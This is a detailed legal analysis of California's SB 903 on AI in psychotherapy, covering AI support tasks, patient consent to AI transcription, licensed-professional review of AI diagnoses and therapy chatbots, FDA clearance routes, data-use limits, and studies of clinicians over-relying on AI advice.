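The word "only" meant that the rule permitted some uses of AI and banned others. A psychologist could have cited it to justify letting AI draft notes, and a licensing board could have used it against a clinic that left treatment to a chatbot. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences had criticized the spring text for implying rather than stating what it allowed, and its staff thought the July wording was clearer.

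As first written, however, the rule contradicted the next section of the bill. Section 4989.84(b) let AI perform certain clinical acts if a licensed professional reviewed and approved them, and it let FDA-cleared tools talk with patients as part of treatment. Those conversations could not count as support, because both kinds of support exclude psychotherapeutic communication. Under the July text, a clinic using a cleared chatbot would have complied with section 4989.84 but violated section 4989.83.

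Padilla fixed this on August 21 by adding "Except as otherwise provided in Section 4989.84" to the start of the rule. The enrolled text, which GovBuddy reproduces, keeps those words. Section 4989.84(b) lists what AI may not do without approval, but it doesn't explicitly say that AI may do those things with approval. Still, the natural reading is that it may, and the added words would have had little purpose otherwise.

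### Administrative and supplementary support

The enrolled text gives three examples of administrative support and four of supplementary support:

| Task | Kind of support | Review by a licensed professional |
|---|---|---|
| Managing appointments and reminders | Administrative | Not mentioned |
| Processing bills and insurance claims | Administrative | Not mentioned |
| Drafting messages about logistics, without therapeutic advice | Administrative | Not mentioned |
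| Preparing and maintaining patient records, including psychotherapy and progress notes | Supplementary | Not mentioned |
| Analyzing data to track a patient's progress or identify trends | Supplementary | Required |
| Identifying and organizing outside resources or referrals | Supplementary | Not mentioned |
| Using AI tools for documentation, workflow or other functions that "enhance clinical capacity" | Supplementary | Not mentioned, but the professional must stay responsible for all clinical decisions and communications |

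Neither list is complete. Other tasks could have qualified if they helped a licensed professional deliver psychotherapy services and involved no psychotherapeutic communication.

The last item in the table is the broadest, and the Illinois act has no equivalent. It would probably have covered a psychologist who asked AI to summarize recent research on panic disorder. But an AI answer about which treatment would suit a particular patient would have been a therapeutic recommendation, which needed a professional's approval.

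Referrals could also have been hard to classify. Compiling a list of local support groups was clearly supplementary support. But an AI tool that chose between a support group and a hospital program for a particular patient would have been judging the level of care the patient needed, which counted as triage under the bill.

In the April text, the item on data analysis covered only "anonymized" data, a word also used in the Illinois act. Anonymized data is of little use for following one patient's progress, because the therapist needs to know whose data it is. The June text dropped "anonymized" and, as the Board had asked, clearly required a professional's review.

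Padilla did not extend this requirement to the other three supplementary tasks. The Board's staff pointed out in August that the bill would still let AI prepare progress notes without expressly requiring anyone to review them.

Other provisions made the omission less serious. If an AI-drafted note included a new diagnosis or treatment plan, section 4989.84 would have required a professional to approve that part. The professional also had to use AI in a "clinically appropriate" way. A board could reasonably have argued that filing unread notes violated this requirement, though an express duty to read them would have been easier to enforce.

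### How many clinicians use AI for notes

Note-taking is the most common use of AI that psychiatrists report. The American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 practicing members in the United States and Canada, conducted from January 10 to February 1, 2026. Of those surveyed, 20% used AI for clinical notes and 12% for administrative tasks, while 40% had not used AI in their practice.

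The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), the April press release announcing the results, put AI use for note-taking at 26% and for administrative tasks at 16%. The association corrected the numbers in June, lowering the note-taking figure, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its July 1 hearing still said that over a quarter of the psychiatrists surveyed used AI for notes.

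AI use appears to be more common among physicians in general. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians at about the same time. Over 80% used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, mostly for documentation and summaries. That figure includes physicians who use AI only for purposes other than note-taking, such as summarizing research, so it isn't a rate for note-taking.

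AI tools may appeal to psychologists partly because they save time. The National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025) surveyed 528 psychologists in October 2025 and found that those who used AI to reduce administrative work saved an average of 3.9 hours a week.

None of these surveys covers marriage and family therapists or clinical social workers, who make up much of the workforce that SB 903 would have regulated. The surveys are also about a year old, so current use is probably higher.

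### Consent to recording and transcription

Many AI note-takers listen to the session, and the bill set a stricter rule for this than for other kinds of support. Section 4989.83(b) would have barred any person or company from using AI to record or transcribe a psychotherapy session, other psychotherapeutic communication, or triage or screening without first informing the patient and obtaining consent. The rule would have applied even to a tool that turned speech into text without saving any audio.

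The patient had to be told, verbally or in writing, that AI would be used and what the tool's specific purpose was. A legally authorized representative could receive this information and consent on the patient's behalf.

Consent meant a "clear, explicit affirmative act" that unambiguously expressed informed and voluntary agreement. The patient could agree verbally or in writing, but the record had to document it. Three kinds of agreement did not count:

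- accepting general or broad terms of use that describe AI alongside information unrelated to the privacy of medical information;
- hovering over, muting, pausing or closing a piece of digital content;
- agreeing as a result of deceptive actions.

The first exclusion was stricter in April, when it ruled out general terms that combined the description of AI with any "other unrelated information." The June change would probably have let a clinic describe AI in the same form as its other medical privacy terms, but not in a general intake agreement that also covered cancellation fees.

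The bill would also have let patients withdraw their consent. It did not specify whether the therapist or the software company then had to delete existing recordings, or how often a therapist had to ask for consent. A single agreement at the first appointment might have covered a whole course of treatment unless the patient withdrew it.

Under section 4989.83(c), patients who did not consent would not have surrendered "any of their rights to care." A clinic that already owed a patient treatment could not have ended it because the patient refused to be recorded. The protection may have been weaker for new patients, since the clause preserved existing rights and did not clearly create a right to see a particular therapist. A therapist in private practice who relied on AI notes might have argued that turning away a new patient took away no right to care.

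### The Board's preference for written consent

The January text required written consent, as the Illinois act does. The April 7 amendments allowed verbal consent. In a letter quoted by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association said recent amendments had addressed their concerns about patient consent. They also warned that excessive disclosure and documentation requirements would take time away from patients.

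The Board of Behavioral Sciences wanted Padilla to restore the requirement that consent be in writing. It argued that a written agreement shows clearly what the patient was told and accepted, prevents misunderstandings, and gives investigators a record they can verify. The board's August analysis listed the concern as unresolved, and the enrolled text still allowed verbal consent.

The bill's documentation requirement only partly met this objection, because the therapist would have written the record. If a patient later denied having consented, investigators might have had only the therapist's entry and the patient's word. A signed form would usually be better evidence, and asking for one at the start of treatment doesn't seem burdensome. Verbal consent makes more sense for an urgent telephone assessment.

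Some descriptions of the bill did not immediately reflect the April change. The Assembly privacy committee's July analysis quoted Senator Steve Padilla's statement that the bill would require "clear written disclosure" before AI recorded a session. His office's press release after the bill passed mentioned only "clear disclosure."

There was also disagreement about which uses needed consent. Two of the bill's sponsors, the California Psychological Association and the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, described the consent rule as covering all AI support. Their letter in the Assembly committee's analysis said that patients must be informed and give consent when a professional uses AI for support, "including recording or transcribing therapy sessions."

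In August, staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences concluded that consent was intended to apply only to recording and transcribing, a point they had been unsure about in the spring. The text supports their reading, since section 4989.83(b) requires consent only for those two acts and the protection for patients who refuse mentions no others. A therapist would not have needed consent under SB 903 to process an insurance claim with AI.

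### An AI note-taker in a therapy session

Suppose a psychologist sees a patient by video and uses an AI tool to transcribe the session and draft a progress note. The psychologist would have satisfied the consent rule by explaining at the start that AI would transcribe the conversation to prepare notes, and by documenting in the record that the patient said yes.

If the video service displayed a notice and the patient closed it without agreeing, that would not have counted as consent. The psychologist also could not have relied on a box the patient ticked months earlier to accept the service's general terms, if those terms mixed AI with matters unrelated to medical privacy.

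If a patient began to describe an affair halfway through a session and asked the psychologist to turn off the transcription tool, the psychologist would have had to stop transcribing because the patient had withdrawn consent. The bill did not specify whether the psychologist could keep the transcript of the first half.

After the session, the psychologist types a summary of the second half from memory and asks the same tool to turn it into a progress note. This would probably not have required consent under SB 903, since the AI would be neither recording nor transcribing the session. A patient who objected to AI could still have ended up with notes written by AI. The Board received a complaint that a therapist had used AI for notes against a client's wishes. The consent rule would have covered that use only if the AI had recorded or transcribed something.

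If the psychologist's tool suggested a diagnosis in the note, or inferred from the patient's voice that the patient was depressed, a licensed professional would have had to review and approve that output. The bill did not expressly require anyone to review a plain account of what the patient had said. One draft could easily contain both kinds of content, so the safest course would have been to review every note.

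### Records and model training

The company that supplies an AI note-taker may also hold the transcript. Section 4989.85 would have required any use of AI in patient records for psychotherapy services to comply with the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, a California privacy law.

That act forbids health care providers, health plans and contractors to share medical information without the patient's written authorization, subject to exceptions. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, the act also has a rule for outpatient psychotherapy. People who request information about a patient's treatment must generally send a signed request to both the patient and the provider. They must say what information they want and how long they will keep it, and commit to destroying it afterwards. The April version of SB 903 referred only to this psychotherapy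 rule, but from June the bill referred to the whole act.

The April text of Section 4989.85 also flatly prohibited companies from sharing, selling or storing any data obtained from psychotherapy, or training their models on it. Taken literally, this would have undermined the bill's permission to use AI for patient records, because a company that provided the software could not have stored those records.

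On June 8, Padilla limited the prohibition to doing these things "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law." This allowed ordinary record-keeping again but removed most of the ban's effect. The April text would have forbidden a company to train its model on session transcripts even with a patient's valid written authorization, while the enrolled text would have allowed it if no other law prohibited it. A company that obtained identifiable transcripts without any authorization or exception would probably have been breaking privacy law already.

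The qualified ban therefore seems to have added no new limit on how companies could use data. It could have added a new way to enforce the existing limits, because a company that broke a privacy law by misusing therapy data would also have violated SB 903, which the licensing boards would have enforced.

The requirement to comply with the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act might have had slightly more effect. A board could have argued that SB 903 made a software company follow the act when its AI handled psychotherapy records, even if the company was not a provider, health plan or contractor. The company could have replied that it had to follow the act only where the act already applied. The text supports either reading, and lawmakers would have needed to name software companies to settle the question.

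In the National Register of Health Service Psychologists survey, 13.3% of psychologists who actively used AI had entered protected health information into it, meaning identifiable health data covered by HIPAA. This is not necessarily unlawful, since many note-taking programs follow HIPAA's security and confidentiality standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 903 would have required therapists to disclose the purpose of an AI tool, such as drafting notes, but it did not expressly require any explanation of what the company would do with the transcript.

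## The July 2026 rule on review by a licensed professional

Section 4989.83 dealt with support tasks, and section 4989.84(b) dealt with clinical work. It would have barred any person or company from letting AI do certain things "without review and approval by a licensed professional" in connection with psychotherapy services, triage or screening. The enrolled text, which GovBuddy reproduces, lists five acts:

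- making therapeutic decisions;
- directly interacting with patients "in any form of psychotherapeutic communication," unless the FDA has approved or cleared the tool for that use and the tool complies with HIPAA;
- generating therapeutic recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans;
- detecting emotions or mental states;
- performing triage or screening, which means assessing symptoms to decide how urgently, and at what level, a person needs psychotherapy services.

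The bill did not define what counts as making a therapeutic decision or detecting an emotion. A therapy app that moves a patient to a harder exposure exercise is probably making a therapeutic decision. Software that infers anxiety from the pitch of a patient's voice is clearly detecting an emotion. A chatbot that responds with sympathy when a patient types "I've been crying all week" arguably is too.

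The acts overlap. If a patient tells a clinic's intake chatbot about a week of sleeplessness and despair, and the chatbot offers an urgent appointment with a psychiatrist, it has detected a mental state, performed triage and probably generated a therapeutic recommendation. Each act needed approval, although a single review could have covered them all.

### The June 8 and July 2 wordings

The June 8 text listed nearly the same five acts but mentioned approval for only one of them. The table compares it with the July 2 text, using the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the June version and the marked-up bill that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences attached to its August analysis. Padilla did not change this part of the bill after July 2.

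| Act | June 8 text | July 2 text |
|---|---|---|
| Making therapeutic decisions | Banned if the decisions were "independent" | Allowed only with approval |
| Talking with patients as part of therapy | Banned, unless the tool had FDA approval and complied with HIPAA | Allowed only with approval, unless the tool had FDA approval or clearance and complied with HIPAA |
| Generating recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans | Allowed only with approval by "the licensed professional" | Allowed only with approval by "a licensed professional" |
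| Detecting emotions or mental states | Banned | Allowed only with approval |
| Assessing how urgently, and at what level, a person needs care | Banned | Allowed only with approval, under the name "triage or screening" |

These amendments changed what clinics could do, although the committee called them "clarifying amendments." The July version would have let a clinic use AI to detect emotions or triage patients if a psychologist checked every result, while the June version would have prohibited this even with that check. The change to the second act was probably the most important, because it would have let a chatbot without FDA approval treat patients if a professional reviewed and approved what it did. The committee's analysis did not discuss this possibility.

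Deleting "independent" made the rule stricter. Under the June wording, a company could have argued that its AI's decisions were not independent because a psychologist had designed the program or supervised it from a distance. The July wording required approval for every therapeutic decision by AI. The word would also have made little sense next to the new requirement, since a decision that a professional has reviewed and approved is hardly independent.

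The July wording changed "the licensed professional," which suggests the person treating the patient, to "a licensed professional." Under that wording, a psychologist who had never met the patient could apparently have approved a diagnosis. So could a supervised trainee or a social work intern, because the bill's list of licensed professionals includes both.

### The FDA route for therapy chatbots

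A chatbot that met the FDA and HIPAA conditions could have talked with patients as part of their treatment without any professional reviewing the conversation. The FDA's decision had to be "for that use," so a company could not have relied on clearance for a sleep-tracking app to offer therapeutic conversations.

The July 2 amendments deleted the wider exemption, which had covered any AI tool "cleared, authorized, or approved" by the FDA or another federal agency responsible for approving health care AI. To qualify, the clinic had to use the tool for its approved purpose and follow federal requirements. The exemption applied to the whole bill, so a chatbot with FDA approval would not have had to meet the separate conditions for talking with patients, and the rule on consent to AI transcription would not have applied to a transcription tool with FDA clearance.

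The deletion fixed that problem but created another, because the remaining exception covered only conversation. Suppose the FDA cleared a chatbot that treats depression by adapting its exercises to the patient's mood. The chatbot could have talked with the patient without review, but detecting the mood and choosing the next exercise were separate acts on the list with no FDA exception. The company would have argued that clearance for a conversation includes whatever the conversation requires. That reading is sensible, because the exception would otherwise have been nearly useless for such a product, but the text did not settle the question.

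The narrower exception also referred only to devices the FDA had "approved or cleared," while the deleted exemption mentioned authorization as well. The FDA "clears" devices that are similar to one already on the market and "approves" the riskiest devices after a fuller review. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can go through a third route, called De Novo, and the agency usually describes these as "authorized." The first therapy chatbot might well need this route. A licensing board would probably have accepted a De Novo authorization anyway, since nothing suggests that lawmakers meant to exclude it.

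No chatbot could have used the exception so far. As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* report from GAO, the federal government's audit office. Two companies have advertised that their chatbots received an FDA designation for accelerated review, but GAO noted that the designation does not guarantee authorization.

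The FDA does clear other mental health software. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) reported the clearance of a prescription smartphone program for adults with schizophrenia. The program treats "negative" symptoms, such as loss of motivation, alongside outpatient care from a clinician.

The FDA has also begun letting some companies offer products that it has not authorized. Its TEMPO pilot covers digital devices for patients in a new Medicare payment program called ACCESS. According to the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the agency intends not to enforce certain requirements against participants, including premarket authorization. In return, the companies collect data on how patients fare. The FDA has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot.

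In August, MedTech Dive reported that two behavioral health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, had joined the pilot. Limbic's service, Unpacked, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. In California, Unpacked would have needed a licensed professional's review and approval, because joining the pilot is not the approval or clearance required for the exception in SB 903.

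More chatbots may eventually qualify, but the FDA is still working out how to assess them. In August, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before they reach the market and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

### A treatment plan drafted by AI

For every other AI product, compliance would have depended on the phrase "review and approval," which the bill did not define. The phrase is easiest to apply to a document. For example, a psychologist might ask an AI tool to draft a treatment plan for a patient with panic disorder, and the draft might propose twelve weekly sessions, with exposure exercises in the second half. If the psychologist compared the draft with the patient's history, moved the exposure exercises earlier and signed the plan, that would have been enough under any interpretation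 of the phrase.

If the psychologist had instead clicked "approve" after five seconds, there would have been approval but hardly any review. The bill used both words, so a board could have argued that a signature alone was not enough. But the violation would have been hard to prove, because the bill required a record of the patient's consent to AI transcription but not of the professional's review. Investigators might have had to rely on software logs of how long the draft was open.

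The rule was also unclear about timing. It forbade letting AI "generate" a treatment plan without approval, but nobody can review a plan that does not exist yet. The most sensible reading is that a professional had to approve the plan before anyone acted on it. An August amendment supports this reading because it listed some AI tasks that did not need "prior review and approval," which implies that others did. A company could have objected that section 4989.84(b) itself does not include the word "prior," but reviewing a plan after the patient has started it would protect the patient much less.

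The bill did not specify how well the professional had to know the patient. According to the Medical Board of California, existing law allows physicians, including psychiatrists, to diagnose patients and decide on a treatment plan without seeing them in person or interacting with them in real time, if this meets the standard of care. A psychiatrist could therefore sometimes have approved an AI-drafted plan from the patient's records alone. If the plan included prescription drugs, another law would have required an appropriate examination first.

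The bill also did not limit how many plans one person could approve. A psychologist who approved 200 plans in an eight-hour day would have had less than two and a half minutes for each. A board could have argued that such brief review was not "clinically appropriate," the bill's general standard for a professional's use of AI, or it could have adopted a regulation defining review.

Such a regulation could have drawn on proposals from psychology, such as *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, which recommends that software present AI output as a non-authoritative draft and that clinicians actively confirm or edit anything with clinical consequences. Requiring clinicians to edit a plan or write a reason for approving it unchanged would make it harder to approve one unread, though a hurried clinician could still type the same reason every time.

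### A chatbot that talks with a client between sessions

"Review and approval" is much harder to apply to a conversation. Suppose a therapist gives a client with depression a generative chatbot that the FDA has not cleared, for use between sessions. The client writes about feeling worthless, and the chatbot asks what evidence there is for that belief, a standard technique in cognitive behavioral therapy. It is unclear whether the therapist had to approve that question before the client saw it.

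There are two good arguments that the therapist had to approve each reply. First, the definition of psychotherapeutic communication covered "any" interaction of this kind, so each reply arguably needed its own approval. Second, if a therapist could have approved the chatbot once and left it running, the FDA exception would have had almost no purpose, because a company without clearance could have paid a clinician to approve its product.

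The main argument against this reading is that the rule applied to AI that "directly" interacts with patients. If a therapist checks every message before it goes out, the AI is drafting messages for the therapist and arguably not interacting with the client directly, so the July amendment would have permitted almost nothing new. On a looser reading, the therapist could approve the interaction as a whole by choosing the chatbot for the client, limiting what it discusses and reading the transcripts.

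Comments on the bill do not settle whether a licensed professional must approve each message. In a letter that the Assembly committee quoted, the California Psychological Association and the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists said the bill ensured "a human in the loop overseeing the use of AI." Overseeing sounds less demanding than that, but the letter describes a version of the bill from before June 8.

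Staff at the Board of Behavioral Sciences seem to have preferred the stricter reading. In August they doubted that the July text met the Board's request about supervised apps that teach therapy skills. If a therapist's general approval were enough, the July text would already have allowed many of these apps. But the staff did not discuss this possibility, so they may have overlooked it.

The stricter reading would have affected some chatbots much more than others. A chatbot with scripted replies, such as Woebot in its 2017 trial, could have complied easily because a professional could have approved the whole script in advance. Approving each message is also feasible in internet-based therapy, where patients write to a therapist and do not expect an instant reply. Therapists in these programs already read what patients write and draft responses by hand. *Large Language Models as a New Tool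 for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could help with the drafting.

A live voice conversation leaves no time for a clinician to approve each reply in advance. In Limbic's Unpacked service, an AI agent conducts 20-minute therapy sessions by phone with Medicare patients who have depression or anxiety. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time, and can adjust the treatment or take over. As described, no clinician approves the agent's words before it speaks.

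Unpacked would therefore have violated the stricter reading and probably satisfied the looser one. The difference also matters commercially. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can support many more patients because the supply of clinicians limits it less. That advantage would disappear if a clinician had to approve every sentence.

Neither reading fits the text well, perhaps because one short phrase had to cover five very different acts. Approving a product once for all patients seems too little, given the FDA exception. Approving it for a particular client and then promptly reading the transcripts is a more plausible minimum, but a cautious clinic would have asked its licensing board before relying on that.

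Safety alerts are another reason not to require advance approval for everything. To send an alert, software must pick up signs of distress, which probably counts as detecting a mental state, and no one can approve that before it happens. Since the alert goes to a clinician, the clinician's response could reasonably count as the review. Even this would have been a problem under the June text, which banned AI from detecting mental states altogether.

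### Approval of AI triage

The July amendment partly addressed an objection from the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association that the June text would restrict tools that "help direct patients to the right care at the right time." Under the July text, a clinic could have used such tools if a professional reviewed and approved the results.

The July 2026 rule did not satisfy the technology industry. In an August CalMatters article republished by Route Fifty, *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*, Robert Boykin of TechNet said the bill "still puts a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools, despite the statewide shortage of behavioral health workers.

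The delay would have depended on how quickly clinics reviewed the results. A nurse might have confirmed a recommended level of care in a minute during working hours, but a patient who completed the assessment on a Friday night might have waited until Monday. Skipping the review is also risky, because a triage mistake can leave a suicidal patient on an ordinary waiting list.

The National Union of Healthcare Workers, one of the bill's sponsors, thought triage especially needed a rule. Its director of public policy, Benjamin Eichert, told CalMatters that AI had spread fastest in intake and screening. The union had complained to state regulators about an online screening tool at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider. Patients who think they may have anxiety or depression answer multiple-choice questions, and according to the complaint, the tool instantly recommends care. The union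 argued that, at this speed, a licensed professional is unlikely to review the answers. Kaiser said the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions.

CalMatters reported that it was unclear whether SB 903 would apply to the Kaiser tool. That would have depended largely on the bill's definition of AI, which covered systems that can "infer" from their input how to generate outputs. A model trained on past patients' records would infer in this sense, but a questionnaire that adds up points and looks up the total in a fixed table may not. If the Kaiser tool counted as AI, giving patients an instant care recommendation would have been hard to reconcile with the rule. However, an August amendment exempted some AI questionnaires that only pass scores to a professional.

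### "Validating" AI advice

Some press summaries made the rule sound broader than it was. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026), an article in Canadian Lawyer magazine, said the bill would require a licensed professional to "validate AI-generated advice."

"Validate" is a reasonable paraphrase, though it suggests confirming that the advice is correct, but a professional could approve a plan as acceptable without thinking it the best one. "Advice" is more misleading, because section 4989.84(b) covered "therapeutic recommendations," not advice in general, and applied only in connection with psychotherapy services, triage or screening.

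When a general chatbot tells someone how to stop worrying before an exam, the company is probably not providing a service "to diagnose or treat" a disorder, so no professional would have had to validate the answer. The rule would have been much more likely to cover an app that promises to treat insomnia linked to depression.

Cases between these examples are less certain. A user with diagnosed depression might ask a general assistant for a six-week treatment plan and then follow it. The plan looks exactly like something on the list, but whether the rule applied would have depended on whether the company was providing a psychotherapy service or only a general tool that this user chose for treatment. The bill defined psychotherapy services by their purpose but did not specify whether that meant the company's purpose or the user's. The company's seems more natural, because the definition refers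 to services "provided to" diagnose or treat a disorder. On that reading, people who use chatbots instead of a therapist would often have received advice that no professional had reviewed.

Becker's Behavioral Health made a different error in its summary of the bill that the legislature passed, reporting that AI could not "independently" interact with clients. Padilla had used the same word in a statement that the Assembly committee quoted, but the word in the bill is "directly." A chatbot that a therapist supervises closely may not be acting independently, but it still talks directly to the client, so it would have needed approval or FDA clearance.

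### How well clinicians catch AI errors

Review protects patients only if the professional notices when the AI is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this with 46 physicians, who gave 736 answers to questions about medical cases, first unaided and then with help from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help.

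The physicians were less reliable at rejecting bad advice, especially when they judged that the model's cited sources supported it. They resisted incorrect advice 92% of the time without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time with one. They also adopted correct advice more often with a supporting citation (77%) than without one (34%).

The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. Still, the result is worrying for a rule that relies on approval, because a licensed professional would probably approve a treatment plan more readily if it had plausible references, whether or not it suited the patient.

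Experience only partly protects professionals from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

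The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in ordinary practice, because the first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and then 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. But the gap between the groups is relevant to SB 903, which would have let supervised trainees approve AI output on the same terms as psychologists with decades of experience.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking a note may be easier than judging a diagnosis, because a clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what the patient said. But the review found that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

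Studies of physicians may not apply directly to therapists. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns that psychologists, too, may follow wrong AI advice despite contrary evidence or fail to act because the AI did not prompt them, but its clearest example is a randomized trial of physicians. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, a study of people who audit outpatient mental health records, notes that little is known about how trained auditors respond to AI recommendations. Therapists might do better than physicians because they often know their patients well, or worse because psychotherapy rarely offers a scan or blood test that could expose a mistake.

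## Who had to comply, and who answered for a violation

In the enrolled text, which GovBuddy reproduces, SB 903's limits on support tasks, recording, advertising and clinical acts apply to any "individual, corporation, or entity," which covers a psychiatrist, a hospital or a software company. Some of the bill's rules called for approval that only a licensed professional, meaning someone in one of 18 listed categories, could have given.

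Some summaries of the bill did not show that its limits on clinical acts applied to companies. The limits had covered companies since April 7, but until July 2 the official digest at the top of the bill described them as limits on licensed professionals. GovBuddy's summary, last verified on October 1, still describes them that way.

The ban on misusing therapy data applied only to a "company or entity," so it apparently did not cover a therapist acting alone.

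### The 18 categories

The bill lists the categories in no obvious order, but they fall into a few groups:

| Group | Who counted as a licensed professional |
|---|---|
| Physicians | Those who devote a substantial part of their time to psychiatry, or whom the patient reasonably believes to do so |
| Psychologists | Licensed psychologists |
| Therapists and counselors | Licensed marriage and family therapists; licensed professional clinical counselors |
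| Social workers | Licensed clinical social workers, when practicing nonmedical psychotherapy |
| School professionals | School psychologists with a state credential; licensed educational psychologists |
| Nurses | Registered nurses with a master's degree in psychiatric nursing; clinical nurse specialists and nurse practitioners in the same field |
| Supervised trainees (seven categories) | Associates, trainees and interns in psychology, family therapy, counseling and social work |
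| Others | People who counsel minors under section 6924 of the Family Code |

The January version had a shorter list, which named six professions and added anyone else the state authorizes to provide therapy. On April 7, Padilla replaced the list with the definition of "psychotherapist" in section 1010 of the Evidence Code, which determines whose conversations with patients stay out of court. The June 8 text listed the categories instead of referring to that section.

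The California Board of Behavioral Sciences noticed in the spring that section 1010 left out two groups the board oversees, licensed educational psychologists and social work interns. The board thought the omission was probably unintended, and Padilla added both groups. The July 2 amendments also added advanced practice nurses, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This apparently meant psychiatric nurse practitioners, who were on the January list but are not named in section 1010. The committee called the change a refinement and gave no further reason.

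The January list included alcohol and drug counselors, but they were removed in April and never restored. Every version of the bill still covered treatment for substance use disorders. A certified drug counselor could not have approved a treatment plan drafted by AI unless the counselor also held one of the listed licenses. Even using AI to help with the counselor's own notes might not have been allowed, because the bill defined support as tasks that assist a licensed professional. The California Consortium of Addiction Programs and Professionals still supported the bill.

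The wording on physicians had a similar side effect. Family doctors often treat depression, and the bill's definition of psychotherapy services covered prescribing drugs for it. But a family doctor who spends little time on psychiatry would not have qualified unless the patient reasonably believed otherwise. Read literally, the bill would have made that doctor find someone else to approve an AI-generated diagnosis of depression. The patient's belief makes sense as a test in the Evidence Code, since people confide in a doctor because of what they believe about the doctor, but it has little to do with whether the doctor can judge a diagnosis.

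Physicians also had to be authorized to practice "in this state." When the Medical Board of California summarized the July text in August, it instead quoted the older wording, "in any state or nation." The final wording would have prevented a telehealth company from having a psychiatrist licensed only in Nevada approve its AI's output.

### Trainees who could give approval

The January definition required a valid license to provide therapy, which would probably have excluded trainees. In April the bill adopted the Evidence Code definition, which includes them. A patient's privacy matters just as much when the listener is a trainee. This gives courts good reason to protect what the patient says, but it doesn't show that a trainee should approve a diagnosis.

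There was a practical reason to include trainees, though. Support meant assisting a licensed professional, so leaving trainees off the list could have stopped them from using AI even to draft notes. The Board of Behavioral Sciences seems to have had this kind of coverage in mind, because it described the definition as identifying who was "subject to this Act." But the definition also determined who could approve AI's clinical work, so every group Padilla added gained that power.

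Under the bill, a graduate student in a supervised practicum could have approved an AI-drafted treatment plan without the supervisor's countersignature. The entry for social work interns did not mention supervision, although a licensing board would probably have assumed it.

The supervisor would still have had a reason to check, because section 4989.84(c) required licensed professionals to ensure that "anyone under their supervision" used AI appropriately and in compliance with the bill. Approving AI output presumably counts as using AI, so a psychologist whose trainee approved plans without reading them could have faced discipline. This partly preserved the sponsors' accountability argument, since the supervisor had a license to lose even though the trainee did not.

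### Companies that employ no clinician

The bill could have covered a technology company that employed no clinicians and so had no one on staff who could give the required approval. How much this mattered would have depended on the company's connection to treatment.

A company whose chatbot treated users' depression could have denied that it was providing psychotherapy services. If it lost that argument, even using AI to process its bills might not have qualified as support, because support tasks had to assist a licensed professional and the company had none.

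The company could have solved part of the problem by contracting with a psychologist, since the bill did not require the approver to be an employee or to be independent of the company. It could not have approved the output in its own name. The Assembly Committee on Business and Professions noted in its analysis for a June 16 hearing that corporations have no professional rights under the Medical Practice Act. The committee also quoted the Attorney General's advisory, which warned that using AI to override a licensed provider's judgment about a patient's needs may violate the ban on corporations practicing medicine.

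It is harder to say whether the bill covered companies that only sell software to clinics. The June version of section 4989.84(b) restricted companies "when providing psychotherapy services" or conducting triage or screening, and a company that sells a note-taking tool does neither. The July version applied whenever AI was "used in connection with" those services, and it forbade any company to "allow" the listed acts without approval. A software company that built permanent emotion detection into its product arguably allowed it, but the company could have replied that only the clinic did, by deciding to use the tool with patients.

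The Assembly privacy committee did not discuss this change. Staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences summarized the July rule as covering entities "providing psychotherapy," which suggests they did not think it applied to software suppliers. The wording could support either view.

Section 4989.83(a), which limited AI to support tasks, reached beyond providers more clearly because it applied to anyone who "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy services. Neither the bill nor the Assembly committee's analysis explained what "facilitates" meant.

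The word "facilitates" was most likely aimed at platforms that match patients with therapists, host their sessions and collect payment. If its therapists are independent contractors, a platform could say that they provide the therapy and it does not. That defense would have failed because the platform still facilitates the therapy. The platform could then have used AI to send bills, but not to choose a patient's treatment without a licensed professional's approval. The word might also have covered a health insurer that arranges therapy for its members.

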